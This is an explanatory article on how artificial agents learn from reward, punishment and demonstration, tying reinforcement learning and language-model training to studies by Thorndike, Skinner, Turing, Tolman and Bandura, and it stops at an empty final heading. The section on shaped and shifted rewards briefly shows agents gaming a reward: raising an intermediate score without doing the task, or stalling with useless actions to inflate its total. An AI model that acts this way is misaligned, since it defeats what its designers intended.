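# Reward, punishment and learning by watching others in artificial agents

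## What are the ways of teaching a machine a behaviour?

Engineers can program a behaviour into a machine step by step. Nobody knows how to write down all the steps for walking, driving or holding a conversation, so engineers let the machine learn these behaviours. In reinforcement learning, they score what the machine does and it improves by trial and error. The machine can also learn from others who can already do the task, through recordings, live demonstrations or written text.

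Psychologists studied how animals and children learn from reward and punishment, and from watching others, long before anyone had a computer to train, and much of the vocabulary comes from them. They disagreed about whether reward and punishment account for all learning or whether watching somebody act is a separate way to learn. Researchers can test part of this dispute by experimenting with machines, because the engineer decides which signals the learner receives.

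### A robot and a drawer

Suppose a robot arm is in front of a kitchen drawer with a child lock. The arm and the program that drives it form an agent, something that perceives its situation and acts on it. In this simplified example, there are three situations (drawer locked, drawer unlocked but shut, drawer open) and two actions (pressing the catch and pulling the handle). Pulling a locked drawer does nothing. Pressing the catch unlocks it, and the next pull opens it. The engineer also chooses a reward, a number that measures how good an outcome was. The reward is −1 for every action, to discourage unnecessary ones, and +10 when the drawer opens.

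A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each situation. "Always pull" is a bad policy because after ten pulls the arm has a total reward of −10 and the drawer is still shut. "Press if locked, pull if unlocked" earns −1 for the press and then 9 for the pull, a total of 8.

Policies can involve chance, and during learning they usually do, because an arm that never pressed the catch would never learn what pressing does. Suppose the agent always pulls once the drawer is unlocked, but presses the catch of a locked drawer only with probability p. It then needs 1/p actions on average to unlock the drawer, and its average total is 9 − 1/p. This total rises from −1 at p = 0.1 to 7 at p = 0.5 and 8 at p = 1, so learning in this example consists of raising p.

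Pressing the catch earns −1 immediately, the same as a useless pull, but its benefit appears only one step later. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier action caused a later reward. It gets much harder when hundreds of actions lie between the two.

A real robot has camera images and joint angles instead of three neat situations, and its policy is usually a neural network, but the cycle is the same. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes an agent that observes the state (the field's word for the situation), acts, and then observes the next state and a single number, the reward. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) gives the goal as the largest cumulative reward over the whole process, so an agent may do better by accepting a poor reward now to get a better one later.

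### Reward and punishment in animals

In the 1890s the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes that they could leave only by working a latch. A cat would try all sorts of things before one of them opened the door, but with repeated trials it got out sooner. Thorndike saw no need to credit the cat with reasoning. He explained its improvement by the law of effect, which he stated in *Animal Intelligence* (Thorndike, 1911). If satisfaction accompanies or closely follows a response, the response becomes more firmly connected with the situation and so more likely when the situation recurs. Discomfort weakens the connection. Greater satisfaction or discomfort changes the connection more.

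All of this holds "other things being equal", including timing. Thorndike noted that a shock has a strong effect at the moment an animal starts down the wrong path, but the same shock ten or twenty seconds later does little or nothing. Like artificial agents, animals have trouble linking a delayed outcome to the action that caused it, which is known as the credit assignment problem.

B. F. Skinner, the best-known behaviourist of the next generation, kept the finding but left satisfaction, and anything else the animal might feel or expect, out of his account. In one demonstration he watched a hungry pigeon, picked a height that its head seldom reached, and opened a food tray whenever the head rose above that line. The pigeon immediately began to raise its head above the line more often, and soon raised it higher still, so Skinner could move the line up. Within a minute or two the bird's posture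 had changed. Skinner called this operant conditioning, in which a consequence depends on what the animal does and the behaviour becomes more frequent. In Pavlov's experiments, by contrast, food followed the tone whatever the dog did. Reinforcement is this strengthening of a behaviour by its consequences, and a reinforcer is anything found to strengthen a behaviour in this way.

Negative reinforcement strengthens a behaviour, although people often use the term to mean punishment, which works in the opposite direction. The B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Science and Human Behavior, Chapter 12* gives Skinner's definitions. A positive reinforcer, such as food, strengthens the behaviour it follows. A negative reinforcer strengthens a behaviour that removes it. For example, fastening a seat belt stops the chime, so the driver fastens it more readily next time. Punishment adds something unpleasant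 after a behaviour or takes away something pleasant, as a fine does. Skinner defined punishment by this procedure alone and left its effect to experiment, because he doubted that it did more than suppress a behaviour for a while. The more usual definition of punishment now is any consequence that makes the preceding behaviour less likely.

In a machine, reward and punishment are normally higher and lower values on one scale. Many learning methods compare each result with what the agent usually gets, so whether a result is better or worse than usual matters more than whether it is positive or negative. If a robot arm's attempts at the drawer usually score −10, it will come to favour whatever it did in an attempt that scored −1. For an arm that usually scores 8, the same −1 works as a punishment.

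### Turing's child machine

Alan Turing proposed training computers by reward and punishment in a 1948 report, which described a machine he called P-type. The machine starts with an incomplete program. *Child machines*, by the philosopher Diane Proudfoot, explains that a "pain" signal cancels tentative lines of the program and a "pleasure" signal makes them permanent, until the program is complete. Turing had to test this on paper, with a person carrying out the rules by hand, and he found the result disappointing. His method included letting the machine run under a continuous pain signal, and it learned so slowly that it needed a great deal of teaching.

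Two years later, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) set out a wider plan. Programming an adult mind looked like an enormous labour, so he suggested programming something like a child's mind and then educating it, partly through reward and punishment. The machine should be built so that events shortly before a punishment signal become unlikely to recur, while events that lead up to a reward signal become more likely. This is very close to the law of effect, but without the satisfaction and discomfort. Turing remarked that his definitions assume no feelings in the machine. Proudfoot (2014), in *Turing's Three Senses of "Emotional"*, accepts this and reads "pain" as a playful name for what could equally be called a cancellation instruction.

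Turing wrote that rewards and punishments "can at best be a part of the teaching process", because each one carries so little information. He thought the teacher also needed "unemotional" channels, such as a symbolic language. Rewards and punishments would teach the machine to obey orders in that language, and the orders would then greatly reduce the number of rewards and punishments needed. This channel carried instructions rather than demonstrations, so Turing was not proposing that machines learn by watching. But his argument does answer the old dispute in the case of machines, since it implies that reward alone could work but would take a very long time.

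Turing was less sure what kind of body a learning machine should have. In 1948 he considered replacing a whole man with machinery, including cameras, microphones and wheels, and letting the result roam the countryside to find things out for itself. According to Proudfoot, he thought this was probably the "sure" way to produce a thinking machine, but too slow and impracticable. He thought a "brain" with little or no body could work on chess and codes in the meantime, though he expected it to have trouble with languages, which seemed to him to depend too much on sense organs and moving about.

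Turing's 1950 paper suggests starting either with a very abstract activity, such as chess, or by giving the machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teaching it English as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. Turing said he did not know which was right and that both should be tried. He did not worry much about missing legs or eyes, because the education of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, showed him that teaching can succeed as long as teacher and pupil can somehow communicate in both directions.

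### What a learner gets from a score, a demonstration or a video

Suppose someone wants to teach the robot arm to open the drawer using reward alone. The arm tries things and receives numbers. Ten pulls earn it −10, which measures how badly the attempt went but doesn't indicate that the drawer has a catch. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award with Andrew Barto for founding modern reinforcement learning, considers this the defining feature of the method. In *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, an interview in Communications of the ACM, he calls such feedback evaluative, as opposed to instructive. It can come from the world, as when the drawer slides open, or from a teacher who watches and presses a button marked "good" or "bad". Rewards and punishments that another agent gives in order to teach are called evaluative feedback.

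Textbooks differ over how to classify reinforcement learning. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) treats it as a weaker form of supervised learning (training on examples that come with the right answer). *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* treats it as a different kind of learning, because the signal is the environment's response to the learner's own actions. Under either classification, the learner has no target to copy and must try an action, or predict its results, to find out how good it is. The learner does not need a teacher who can do the task, only a person or device that can recognise a good outcome, so it can in principle become better at the task than anyone who could have demonstrated it.

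A labelled demonstration shows which action to take in each situation, which a reward does not. A person steers the arm by remote control while a computer records the camera image and the motor command at each moment. The record pairs the locked drawer with a press and the unlocked drawer with a pull. Engineers can then train a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation, a method called behaviour cloning, so the arm does not have to find the catch by chance. However, the record does not include any measure of how good the actions were. Suppose the demonstrator habitually tugs twice at the locked drawer before pressing the catch, for a total of 6 where 8 was possible. One in three recorded actions at a locked drawer is then a press. A clone that responds only to the present situation will press with probability 1/3, and by the formula above its average total is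 9 − 3 = 6. This equals the demonstrator's total, and the data contain nothing that would let the clone improve on it.

A video alone contains even less information. It shows a hand go under the lip of the drawer and the drawer come out, but it doesn't include motor commands or show how hard the hand presses, and the fingers may hide the catch from the camera. The robot arm also has a gripper instead of a hand, so even a perfect description of the finger movements would not settle what the arm should do. Finding which of one's own actions matches an action seen in a different body is called the correspondence problem. The advantage of video is that there is so much of it. People have filmed themselves doing nearly everything, and hardly any of that footage comes with commands that a robot could execute.

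### Learning from others, and the case of language models

Social learning is any learning helped by observing or interacting with others, or with what they leave behind. A child who finds a drawer that someone left ajar, and so discovers that it opens, has learned socially. Observational learning is learning from watching others' actions and their consequences, whether or not the learner copies the actions. Imitation is copying the form of another's action, such as the particular way someone moves their fingers under the drawer's lip to open it.

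Thorndike doubted that imitation was a separate way to learn. He granted that people and animals often do what others do, but thought instinct, habit and the law of effect explained these cases, including how infants learn to talk.

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn to talk first from human examples and then from reward. In the first stage, engineers train the model on an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people, to predict each next word or piece of a word from the ones before. The preceding text is the situation and the word the writer chose is the correct action, so this amounts to cloning the behaviour of writers. Engineers usually add a smaller collection of good answers to typical requests. In the reward stage, the model's own answers are scored, and training makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. The scores can come from human judgement.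 People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which one they prefer, and its prediction serves as the reward. Scores can also come from a program that checks whether a calculation is right or whether computer code passes its tests. In the interview with Communications of the ACM, Sutton classes language models as learning from humans because they mimic people and have no goals of their own, though he grants that their makers also use the tools of reinforcement learning. Language models handle languages far better than Turing expected of a machine without a body.

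## How does an agent learn from reward and punishment?

An agent can use reward in two main ways. In temporal-difference learning, it learns to predict how much reward will follow from each situation and chooses actions that lead to situations where it predicts more reward. In policy-gradient learning, it directly changes the probabilities of its actions based on how an attempt turned out. Many systems combine the two.

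### Learning to predict reward

The value of a situation is the total reward the agent can expect from then on if it follows its policy. For a robot arm that always presses the catch of a locked drawer and then pulls, the locked drawer has a value of 8 and the unlocked drawer a value of 9. The arm starts without these values, so it keeps an estimate of each, written V, and corrects it over time.

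After each action the arm has received a reward r and is in a new situation s′. The reward plus the estimate for s′ is a better guess about the old situation s than the old estimate was, because it includes something that really happened. The gap between the two is the prediction error, or temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 1 they count in full. The agent then moves its old estimate part of the way towards the new guess, and the step size α sets how far:

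V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

In this example, γ = 1, α = 1/2 and all estimates start at 0. On the first attempt, the arm presses the catch and receives −1. The unlocked drawer still has an estimate of 0, so the error is −1 and the estimate for the locked drawer drops to −0.5, which makes pressing look like a mistake. The arm then pulls and receives 9, which raises the estimate for the unlocked drawer to 4.5. On the second attempt, pressing again earns −1, but the unlocked drawer now has an estimate of 4.5. The error is therefore −1 + 4.5 − (−0.5) = 4, and the estimate for the locked drawer rises to 1.5. With more attempts, the estimates approach 8 for the locked drawer and 9 for the unlocked drawer.

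Temporal-difference learning assigns credit to the press by raising its predicted reward once the open drawer has come to predict reward. The basic version carries credit back only one step per attempt, which is slow in a long task, but some variants carry it back further. To turn predictions into behaviour, the agent can keep an estimate for each action in each situation and usually choose the action with the highest estimate.

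The agent could instead wait for the final total and correct all its estimates against that. *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, compares the two approaches using a driver who keeps predicting how long the trip home will take. On leaving the highway, the driver expects 15 more minutes but gets stuck behind a truck and needs 23. A driver who waits until the end finds an error of 8 minutes and, with a step size of 1/2, raises the estimate by 4. A temporal-difference learner can update the estimate during the trip. Ten minutes after the exit, behind the truck, the driver expects another 10 minutes. The predicted time from the exit is now 20 minutes instead of 15, so the driver can immediately raise the earlier estimate by 2.5 minutes.

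In the 1988 article that introduced the theory of temporal-difference methods, Sutton pointed out that the learner needs no special teacher because its ordinary observations supply the training examples. The idea behind the methods came from research on animals, in which things that predict reward come to act as rewards themselves, as Barto explained to Communications of the ACM. Later, people who knew the algorithm noticed that data from Wolfram Schultz's experiments on dopamine in the brain closely resembled the algorithm's behavior.

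### Changing the policy directly

A policy-gradient method makes the actions of a good attempt more likely and those of a bad attempt less likely. If θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy network, a simple version of the update is

θ ← θ + α(R − b) Σ ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to change θ to make that action more likely. The sum runs over all the actions in the attempt. R is the attempt's total reward, and b is a baseline, usually the average total so far. The update makes every action in the attempt more likely when R is above b and less likely when R is below b.

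Suppose an arm presses or pulls a locked drawer with equal probability, and its total reward averages 7. In a good attempt, it presses at once and scores 8, one above average. With a step size of 0.1 and the simplest kind of policy, which stores one preference number per action, the probability of pressing rises from 0.50 to about 0.52. In a bad attempt, the arm pulls three times before it presses and scores 5, two below average. The update discourages all three pulls, but it also discourages the press, the only useful action. Because there were three pulls and only one press, the probability of pressing still rises, from 0.50 to about 0.60.

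This method assigns credit crudely, giving every action the same share, and relies on many attempts to sort out which actions matter. Useless actions turn up more often in bad attempts, so over many attempts they earn less credit than useful ones. The problem is much larger for language models, which engineers mostly train this way when they use reward. An answer consists of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token is an action. *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (2026) describes credit assignment as a central bottleneck, since the model produces hundreds or thousands of tokens and gets one number at the end.

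Behaviour cloning uses nearly the same formula. The actions come from a demonstrator instead of the learner, and 1 replaces R − b, so training makes every recorded action more likely.

### Exploration and a lock with four steps

With both mechanisms, the agent learns only from the actions it tries, so it has to explore by sometimes taking actions that don't currently look best. The simplest way is to act at random a small fraction of the time. A more careful way is to add a bonus to the estimates for actions it has rarely tried, because those estimates are the least certain.

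Turing recommended including a random element in a learning machine. He saw learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher, and thought there would usually be many satisfactory solutions. A systematic search might have to work through an enormous block of failures first, while a random search could find a solution anywhere and wouldn't need to keep track of what it had tried.

Random search works badly when solutions are rare. For example, suppose an agent faces a lock that opens only after four correct steps, with ten choices at each step, and gets a reward only if the lock opens. There are 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 combinations and one of them works, so random guessing takes 10,000 tries on average. Keeping a list of failed combinations to avoid repeating them only halves this, to about 5,000.

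Researchers call such a reward sparse. A policy-gradient agent learns even less from it than an agent with a list. As long as every attempt scores 0, the average b is also 0, so R − b is 0 and the policy doesn't change. *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) proves more generally that the policy gradient shrinks towards zero as rewards become sparser.

### How much can one attempt teach?

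Information theory gives a measure of the difficulty. One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. In *bits per sample*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel uses two standard formulas to compare learning from labelled answers with learning from pass or fail. If p is the probability that the learner would have produced the right answer, seeing that answer provides −log₂ p bits. Learning only whether its own attempt passed provides, on average, at most

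−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

For the lock, p is 1/10,000, so one labelled demonstration provides about 13.3 bits, which fully specifies the combination. A first try provides about 0.0015 bits on average, roughly 9,000 times less, because the learner is almost certain to fail and learns almost nothing new when it does. The pass-or-fail signal provides the most information, one full bit, when the agent succeeds half the time. Patel suggests that this is why reinforcement learning often depends on practice tasks that get harder as the learner improves.

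Turing made an early form of this argument when he wrote that, without another channel of communication, the information that reaches a pupil can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. His example was a child learning to recite the poem "Casabianca" by guessing the text as in Twenty Questions, with a blow for every "no". Turing's limit is a best case. A teacher who answered well-chosen questions, such as whether the first digit is above 4, could convey the lock's combination in 14 answers. The lock shows only whether a complete guess is right, so the learner needs thousands of guesses.

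*LoRA Without Regret*, a recent paper by researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines, makes similar estimates for language models. It notes that the direction of a policy-gradient update depends only on what the model did. All the information about the task is in the single number that scales the update, so each attempt provides about one bit, however long it is. By this count, training on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each supplies at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, was trained on 5.3 million attempts, which supplied at most 5.3 million bits.

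In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compared reinforcement learning with ordinary training on text. He estimated that a model predicting text can learn about 3 bits from each token for most of its training. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it gets a pass or fail learns less than 0.0001 bits per token, and on the longest tasks the figure may be a hundred times lower. Ord expected reinforcement learning to produce deep but narrow abilities as a result. He also stressed that these figures are ceilings on what a model could learn, and that some bits are less useful than others, such as those spent on the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

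In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on worked solutions. They trained a language model with about 7 billion adjustable numbers on school-level word problems, but allowed the training to change only 13 numbers. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score from 76% to 91%, while supervised training raised it to 83%. Their explanation is that a worked solution doesn't indicate which of its features matter, so the model has to learn the wording along with the method. With reward, features that help the answer are associated with high scores, and the effects of other features cancel out over many attempts. The size of the gain is uncertain, since the same paper elsewhere reports a score of 88% for the model before this training. The model may also have seen similar problems in its original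 training.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay replying to Ord and Patel, accepts that reward carries few bits but argues that nearly all of them concern the task. A few bits are enough for a model that can almost do the task already, but learning a language from nothing would take vastly more. I think this is consistent with the lock example, because an agent that had narrowed the combination down to two possibilities would need only one try to find out which was right.

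### Making the signal denser

Designers can make the search easier by rewarding progress. If the lock clicks after each correct step and each click earns a reward, the agent can find the steps one at a time. Random guessing then takes ten tries per step on average, or 40 in all instead of 10,000, and the first guess yields about 0.47 bits of information instead of 0.0015. However, the agent can repeat the same steps to collect the same intermediate reward over and over, unless the designer sets the rewards so that going in a circle earns nothing. Intermediate rewards also give the agent another score that it might raise without doing the task.

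When nobody knows which steps count as progress, designers can instead give the agent a bonus for novelty, called an intrinsic reward or curiosity bonus. One common form shrinks each time the agent returns to the same situation. Another rewards the agent for reaching situations it predicts badly. With such a bonus, a robot in a maze will keep moving into unvisited corridors even while the exit, the only real reward, is still far away. The bonus helps only if the agent can perceive that something has changed. If a lock looks and sounds the same after every wrong step, the bonus only discourages repeated guesses.

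A teacher can also grade the individual steps of an attempt. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares ordinary reinforcement learning to playing chess without a coach, where the player learns who won but not which moves decided the game. In its method, a student model writes an answer and a stronger model grades each token by how likely it would have been to write that token itself. In one example, the student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The heaviest penalties fell on the phrases where its reasoning went wrong. The final answer was also wrong but received no penalty, because it followed from the preceding text.

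In a direct comparison, a model trained by reinforcement learning took 70 steps to reach a certain level in mathematics. A fresh copy of the model, graded token by token, reached that level in fewer than 10 steps, but its grader was the model that the 70 steps had produced. Token-by-token grading passes on a skill quickly, but only once another model has learned it.

Written feedback can do part of this without a stronger model. A program that fails a test usually produces an error message, but ordinary reinforcement learning reduces it to a reward of zero. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) shows the model the message, sees how its predictions change, and trains it to make the improved predictions without the message. On difficult pass-or-fail problems, the method matched the success rate of repeated sampling with a third as many attempts. The error message serves much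 the same purpose as Turing's "unemotional" channel.

### Is punishment just reward with a minus sign?

A machine's punishments are just low rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward matters only if the agent can influence how long the task lasts.

If every attempt lasts exactly 100 actions, adding 2 to each reward raises every total by 200, so the best behaviour stays the same. TUM's *Machine Learning Worksheet 6* includes an exercise to prove that only the differences between rewards matter in a task with +1 at the goal, −1 at the edge of the world and 0 elsewhere. The best behaviour also stays the same in a task that never ends, provided that the discount factor γ is below 1, because adding C to each reward raises every value by C/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, for example, adding 2 to each reward raises every value by 20.

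The drawer task is different because the attempt ends when the drawer opens. An arm that opens it in n actions scores 10 − n, so it does best by finishing quickly. If the engineer adds C to every reward, the total becomes 10 + (C − 1)n. With C = 2 this is 10 + n, and the arm scores more the longer it takes. Under a limit of 100 actions, its best plan is to pull uselessly 98 times, then press the catch and open the drawer, for a total of 110. *RL Solutions Chap3*, a set of worked answers to Sutton and Barto's exercises, gives similar cases in which an agent prefers to stay in a maze or to win at tic-tac-toe as late as possible.

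Subtracting a constant can be just as harmful. Suppose the arm has a third action, giving up, which has a reward of −1 and ends the attempt. Opening the drawer scores 8 and giving up scores −1, so the arm should open the drawer. If we subtract 10 from every reward, opening the drawer scores −12 because it takes two actions. Giving up takes only one and scores −11, so it becomes the best policy.

Adding the same constant to every reward can slow learning, even when it doesn't change which behaviour is best. If all rewards are large and positive and the method has no baseline, each update strengthens whatever the agent did, good or bad, and the agent learns which actions are better only from differences in how much each is strengthened. Subtracting the average reward largely removes this problem.

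### Training on failures alone

Reward and punishment also differ in what they teach. A reward shows an agent one thing that worked, whereas a punishment rules out one thing and leaves open what to do instead. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested the two separately in language models, using "negative reinforcement" to mean what psychologists call punishment. The researchers had Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model already strong in mathematics, attempt 7,500 problems eight times each. A program scored correct answers +1 and incorrect ones −1. One copy of the model learned only from its correct answers, another only from its incorrect ones, and others from both.

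The researchers then measured how many test problems each copy solved in one attempt, and how many it solved at least once in 256 attempts. The second number shows whether the model can still find varied solutions. The test problems came from MATH, a large collection, and from AIME 2025 and AMC23, which are drawn from American competitions.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts | AMC23, 1 attempt | AMC23, 256 attempts |
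|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% | 41.0% | 100.0% |
| Failures only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% | 60.9% | 100.0% |
| Successes only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% | 62.6% | 92.5% |
| Both (PPO, a standard method) | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% | 62.0% | 97.5% |
| Both, with successes at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% | 62.0% | 97.5% |

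When the model was only punished for wrong answers and never rewarded for correct ones, it improved almost as much as when it received both signals. Training only on successes also improved its accuracy on single attempts, but the model could no longer solve some problems that it could previously solve given enough tries. The MATH figures are the most reliable. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a 3.3-point gap there is a difference of one problem.

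Suppose a model choosing its next token gives option A a probability of 0.5, B 0.3, C 0.15 and everything else 0.05. If it picks A and the answer turns out wrong, the update rule lowers A's score by 0.25 units and raises B's by 0.15, C's by 0.075 and the rest by 0.025. Most of what A loses goes to B, the next most probable option. If the answer turns out right, the same changes happen in reverse, so A goes up and B goes down the most, even if B would have led to another correct solution. Over many updates, however, rewards concentrate the model on a few solutions, while punishments spread its choices over the plausible alternatives. Training on failures also stops once the model no longer fails.

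All this depends on the model having good alternatives to fall back on. In the four-step lock, punishing one wrong combination spreads its probability over 9,999 others, nearly all of them also wrong. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) repeated the comparison on tasks where the model was strong and tasks where it was weak. Failures and successes worked about equally well where the model was strong, but successes were the more dependable signal where it was weak. Zhu and colleagues used only Qwen models, and found that performance declined when they trained on failures alone for hundreds of steps, but not when they mixed in down-weighted successes.

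Agents also learn more from some failures than from others. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) trained models on multiple-choice questions and found a phase in which wrong answers improved them far more per example than right ones. Plausible wrong answers had the largest effect, and training on right answers alone hardly reduced the probability the models assigned to them. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) builds on this by training a separate model to produce wrong answers with convincing reasoning for use in training. In *Learning from Mistakes* (2026), Tian and colleagues trained models directly on reasoning that had ended in a wrong answer, which can improve results on kinds of problems the training didn't cover.

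## Is reinforcement enough to explain learning?

People who say that reinforcement is enough can mean at least three things. A psychologist may mean that all learning is the strengthening of responses by their consequences. An AI researcher may mean that an agent that became good enough at maximising reward would acquire every ability we call intelligence. An engineer may mean that reward alone is a practical way to train a machine.

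One of these claims can be true without the other, even for the four-step lock. An agent that maximises its reward will open the lock, so reward is a sufficient objective for this task. But reward is a poor way to train the agent, because the agent has to find the combination by guessing. An agent that instead watches somebody enter the combination and remembers it has learned something before making any response that a consequence could strengthen.

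The psychologist's claim that reinforcement explains all learning is false for machines. Behaviour cloning changes a policy even though the learner takes no actions and receives no rewards. We could call every correct prediction a reward, since behaviour cloning and reinforcement learning have nearly the same update formula, but then "reinforcement" would cover any learning that reduces an error and the claim would no longer rule anything out. Nobody can look up the learning rule of a rat or a child, so psychologists had to work it out from behaviour.

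### Rats in a maze without food

In the first half of the twentieth century, the leading theory of learning held that experience strengthens connections between what an animal senses and what it does. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (2013) recounts that the theory's supporters liked to compare the animal to a telephone switchboard, which connects incoming signals to outgoing ones. The American psychologist Edward Tolman thought that rats also learn what leads to what, and can do so without reward.

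In 1930 Tolman and Charles Honzik ran three groups of rats through a difficult maze, one run per rat per day, and counted the wrong turns. One group found food at the end every day, another never did, and the third did only from day 11 onwards. Ormrod (2008) explains in *Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques* that if learning required reinforcement, the third group should have made no progress until day 11 and then improved gradually, as the regularly fed rats had in their first days.

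According to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, the third group had caught up by day 12 with the rats that had found food every day, after eating in the maze only once. Ormrod adds that they went on to make fewer errors than the regularly fed group. Tolman concluded that the rats had been learning the maze all along but had lacked a reason to show it. Learning that does not yet appear in behaviour is called latent learning.

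The law of effect does not easily explain this result, but a behaviourist could reply that something other than food may have been reinforcing the rats, since both groups without food improved somewhat during the first ten days. A rat that reaches the end gets out of the maze, which it may find rewarding, and a dead end forces it to turn round, which may be mildly punishing. These small consequences could have built up the right habits, and the food could then have made the rats use them. The theory of Clark Hull, another leading learning theorist of the period, allowed for this kind of explanation because it had separate terms for habit strength and incentive.

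Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and criticised them for treating the question of whether learning needs reinforcement as settled. The errors Jensen lists include the claims that latent learning experiments prove beyond doubt that learning needs no reinforcement, and that no behavioural theory can explain these experiments. Jensen also objects to textbooks that attribute to Skinner the view that learning requires reinforcement.

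However, anyone who gives this reply concedes most of what Tolman wanted to establish, because it explains the sudden improvement by saying that the food changed what the rats did, not what they knew. It is still disputed whether the rats needed some consequence, however slight, to learn the maze at all. Tolman and Honzik's experiment can't settle that, because running a maze always has some consequence for the rat.

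### Learning a map before there is a reward

Reinforcement learning offers a more exact account of latent learning. The methods described so far are model-free, meaning the agent stores predictions of reward or probabilities of actions, but not where each action leads. A model-based agent also learns a model of its surroundings. For each situation and action, it stores which situation came next and what reward came with it. It can learn which situation comes next by comparing its predictions with what it sees, even if every reward is zero.

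Suppose a maze has five junctions in a row, food at the end is worth 10, every other reward is 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A temporal-difference learner that finds no food for ten days has a prediction error of 0 at every step, so its estimates stay at 0. On day 11 it finds food and, with a step size of 1/2, raises its estimate for the last junction to 5, while the other four remain at 0. On day 12 the estimate for the fourth junction rises to 2.25, and the estimate for the first junction doesn't change until day 15.

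A model-based agent in the same maze spends the first ten days recording which turn leads to which junction. On day 11 it adds the fact that there is food at the end. It can then work backwards through its records to calculate values of 10, 9, 8.1, 7.29 and 6.56 for the five junctions, from last to first. By the start of day 12 it can choose the right turn everywhere, as the rats did.

Some model-free methods credit every step of a run as soon as the agent reaches the food, but that would include any wrong turns along the way. A curiosity bonus could explain why a rat explores an empty maze, but the rat would still need some record of where the turns led in order to use them once the food appeared.

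Sutton and Barto's textbook compares such models with the "cognitive maps" that Tolman thought animals form. A model-based agent's only objective is reward, yet it learns most of its model of the maze while no reward is available. Someone can therefore reject the psychologist's claim about strengthened responses and still accept the AI researcher's claim about the objective.

Tolman's maps contained more than a list of turns. In 1946 Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish trained rats to take an indirect route to food, then blocked the route and offered 18 other alleys that fanned out from the same place. If the rats had only learned a response to the old alley, they should have chosen the alleys beside it. Ormrod reports that few did, and that the rats most often chose the alley that would have been a shortcut to the food. A meta-analysis, *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (2026), found that this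 result replicates poorly and found little evidence for such shortcuts. This counts against a map with distances and directions. It doesn't affect latent learning, because an agent that stores only the turns it has taken can still plan a familiar route, even though it can't work out a new one.

### Children and the punished model

Tolman's rats walked through the maze themselves, but the psychologist Albert Bandura asked whether a child could learn an action without performing it. In 1941, Neal Miller and John Dollard had proposed that a child learns by imitation when it is rewarded for matching what somebody else does. UTEP's teaching notes *Albert Bandura* point out that this makes learning by observation a kind of operant conditioning. Bandura objected that a child who must perform an act before learning it needs some way to produce it the first time. On this view, Miller and Dollard had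 explained why children keep imitating an act they can already do, but not how they learn it.

In a study published in 1965, Bandura showed 66 nursery-school children a film in which an adult, called the model, attacked a large inflated doll. The film had three endings. In one, a second adult praised the model as a "strong champion" and gave the model sweets and soft drinks. In another, as Psychology of Learning's *The Bobo Doll Studies & Media Violence* describes, the second adult called the model a bully and spanked the model with a rolled-up magazine. In the third, nothing happened to the model.

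Bandura then left each child alone with the doll and some toys, without instructions, and recorded which of the model's acts the child copied. Children who had seen the model punished copied fewer acts than the others. Children who had seen the model rewarded copied about as many as those who had seen no consequences.

In the second half of the experiment, Bandura offered all the children stickers and juice for every act of the model's that they could reproduce. The children who had seen the model punished could now reproduce as many acts as the rest, so they must have learned them from the film and held back at first. Macmillan's chart of the results also shows that the children in general had learned more than they first displayed.

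Bandura interpreted this as a difference between acquiring a behaviour and performing it. In his view, the children acquired the acts by contiguity, meaning they connected things they saw happen together. What happened to the person in the film mainly affected whether the children performed those acts. As in Tolman's experiment, behaviour changed faster after the incentive changed than new learning could easily explain. A model-based agent would do the same if watching the film added to its model both how to attack the doll and what happens to people who do. The offer of juice would then change the reward the agent expected, and therefore its behaviour.

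The experiment is strong evidence against Miller and Dollard's theory in its original form. The children in the punishment group had mostly not performed the acts and had received nothing for them, and the juice came too late to help them learn. The experiment is weaker evidence against reinforcement in general. A four-year-old has had years of praise for copying adults, and some theorists think this praise produces a general tendency to copy, which would make reinforcement an indirect cause of the children's learning in the experiment. The acts were also fairly easy. Children of that age already know how to punch, kick and swing a mallet, so they learned from the film a new combination of familiar movements and something to do with that doll.

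### Bumblebees and a box with two steps

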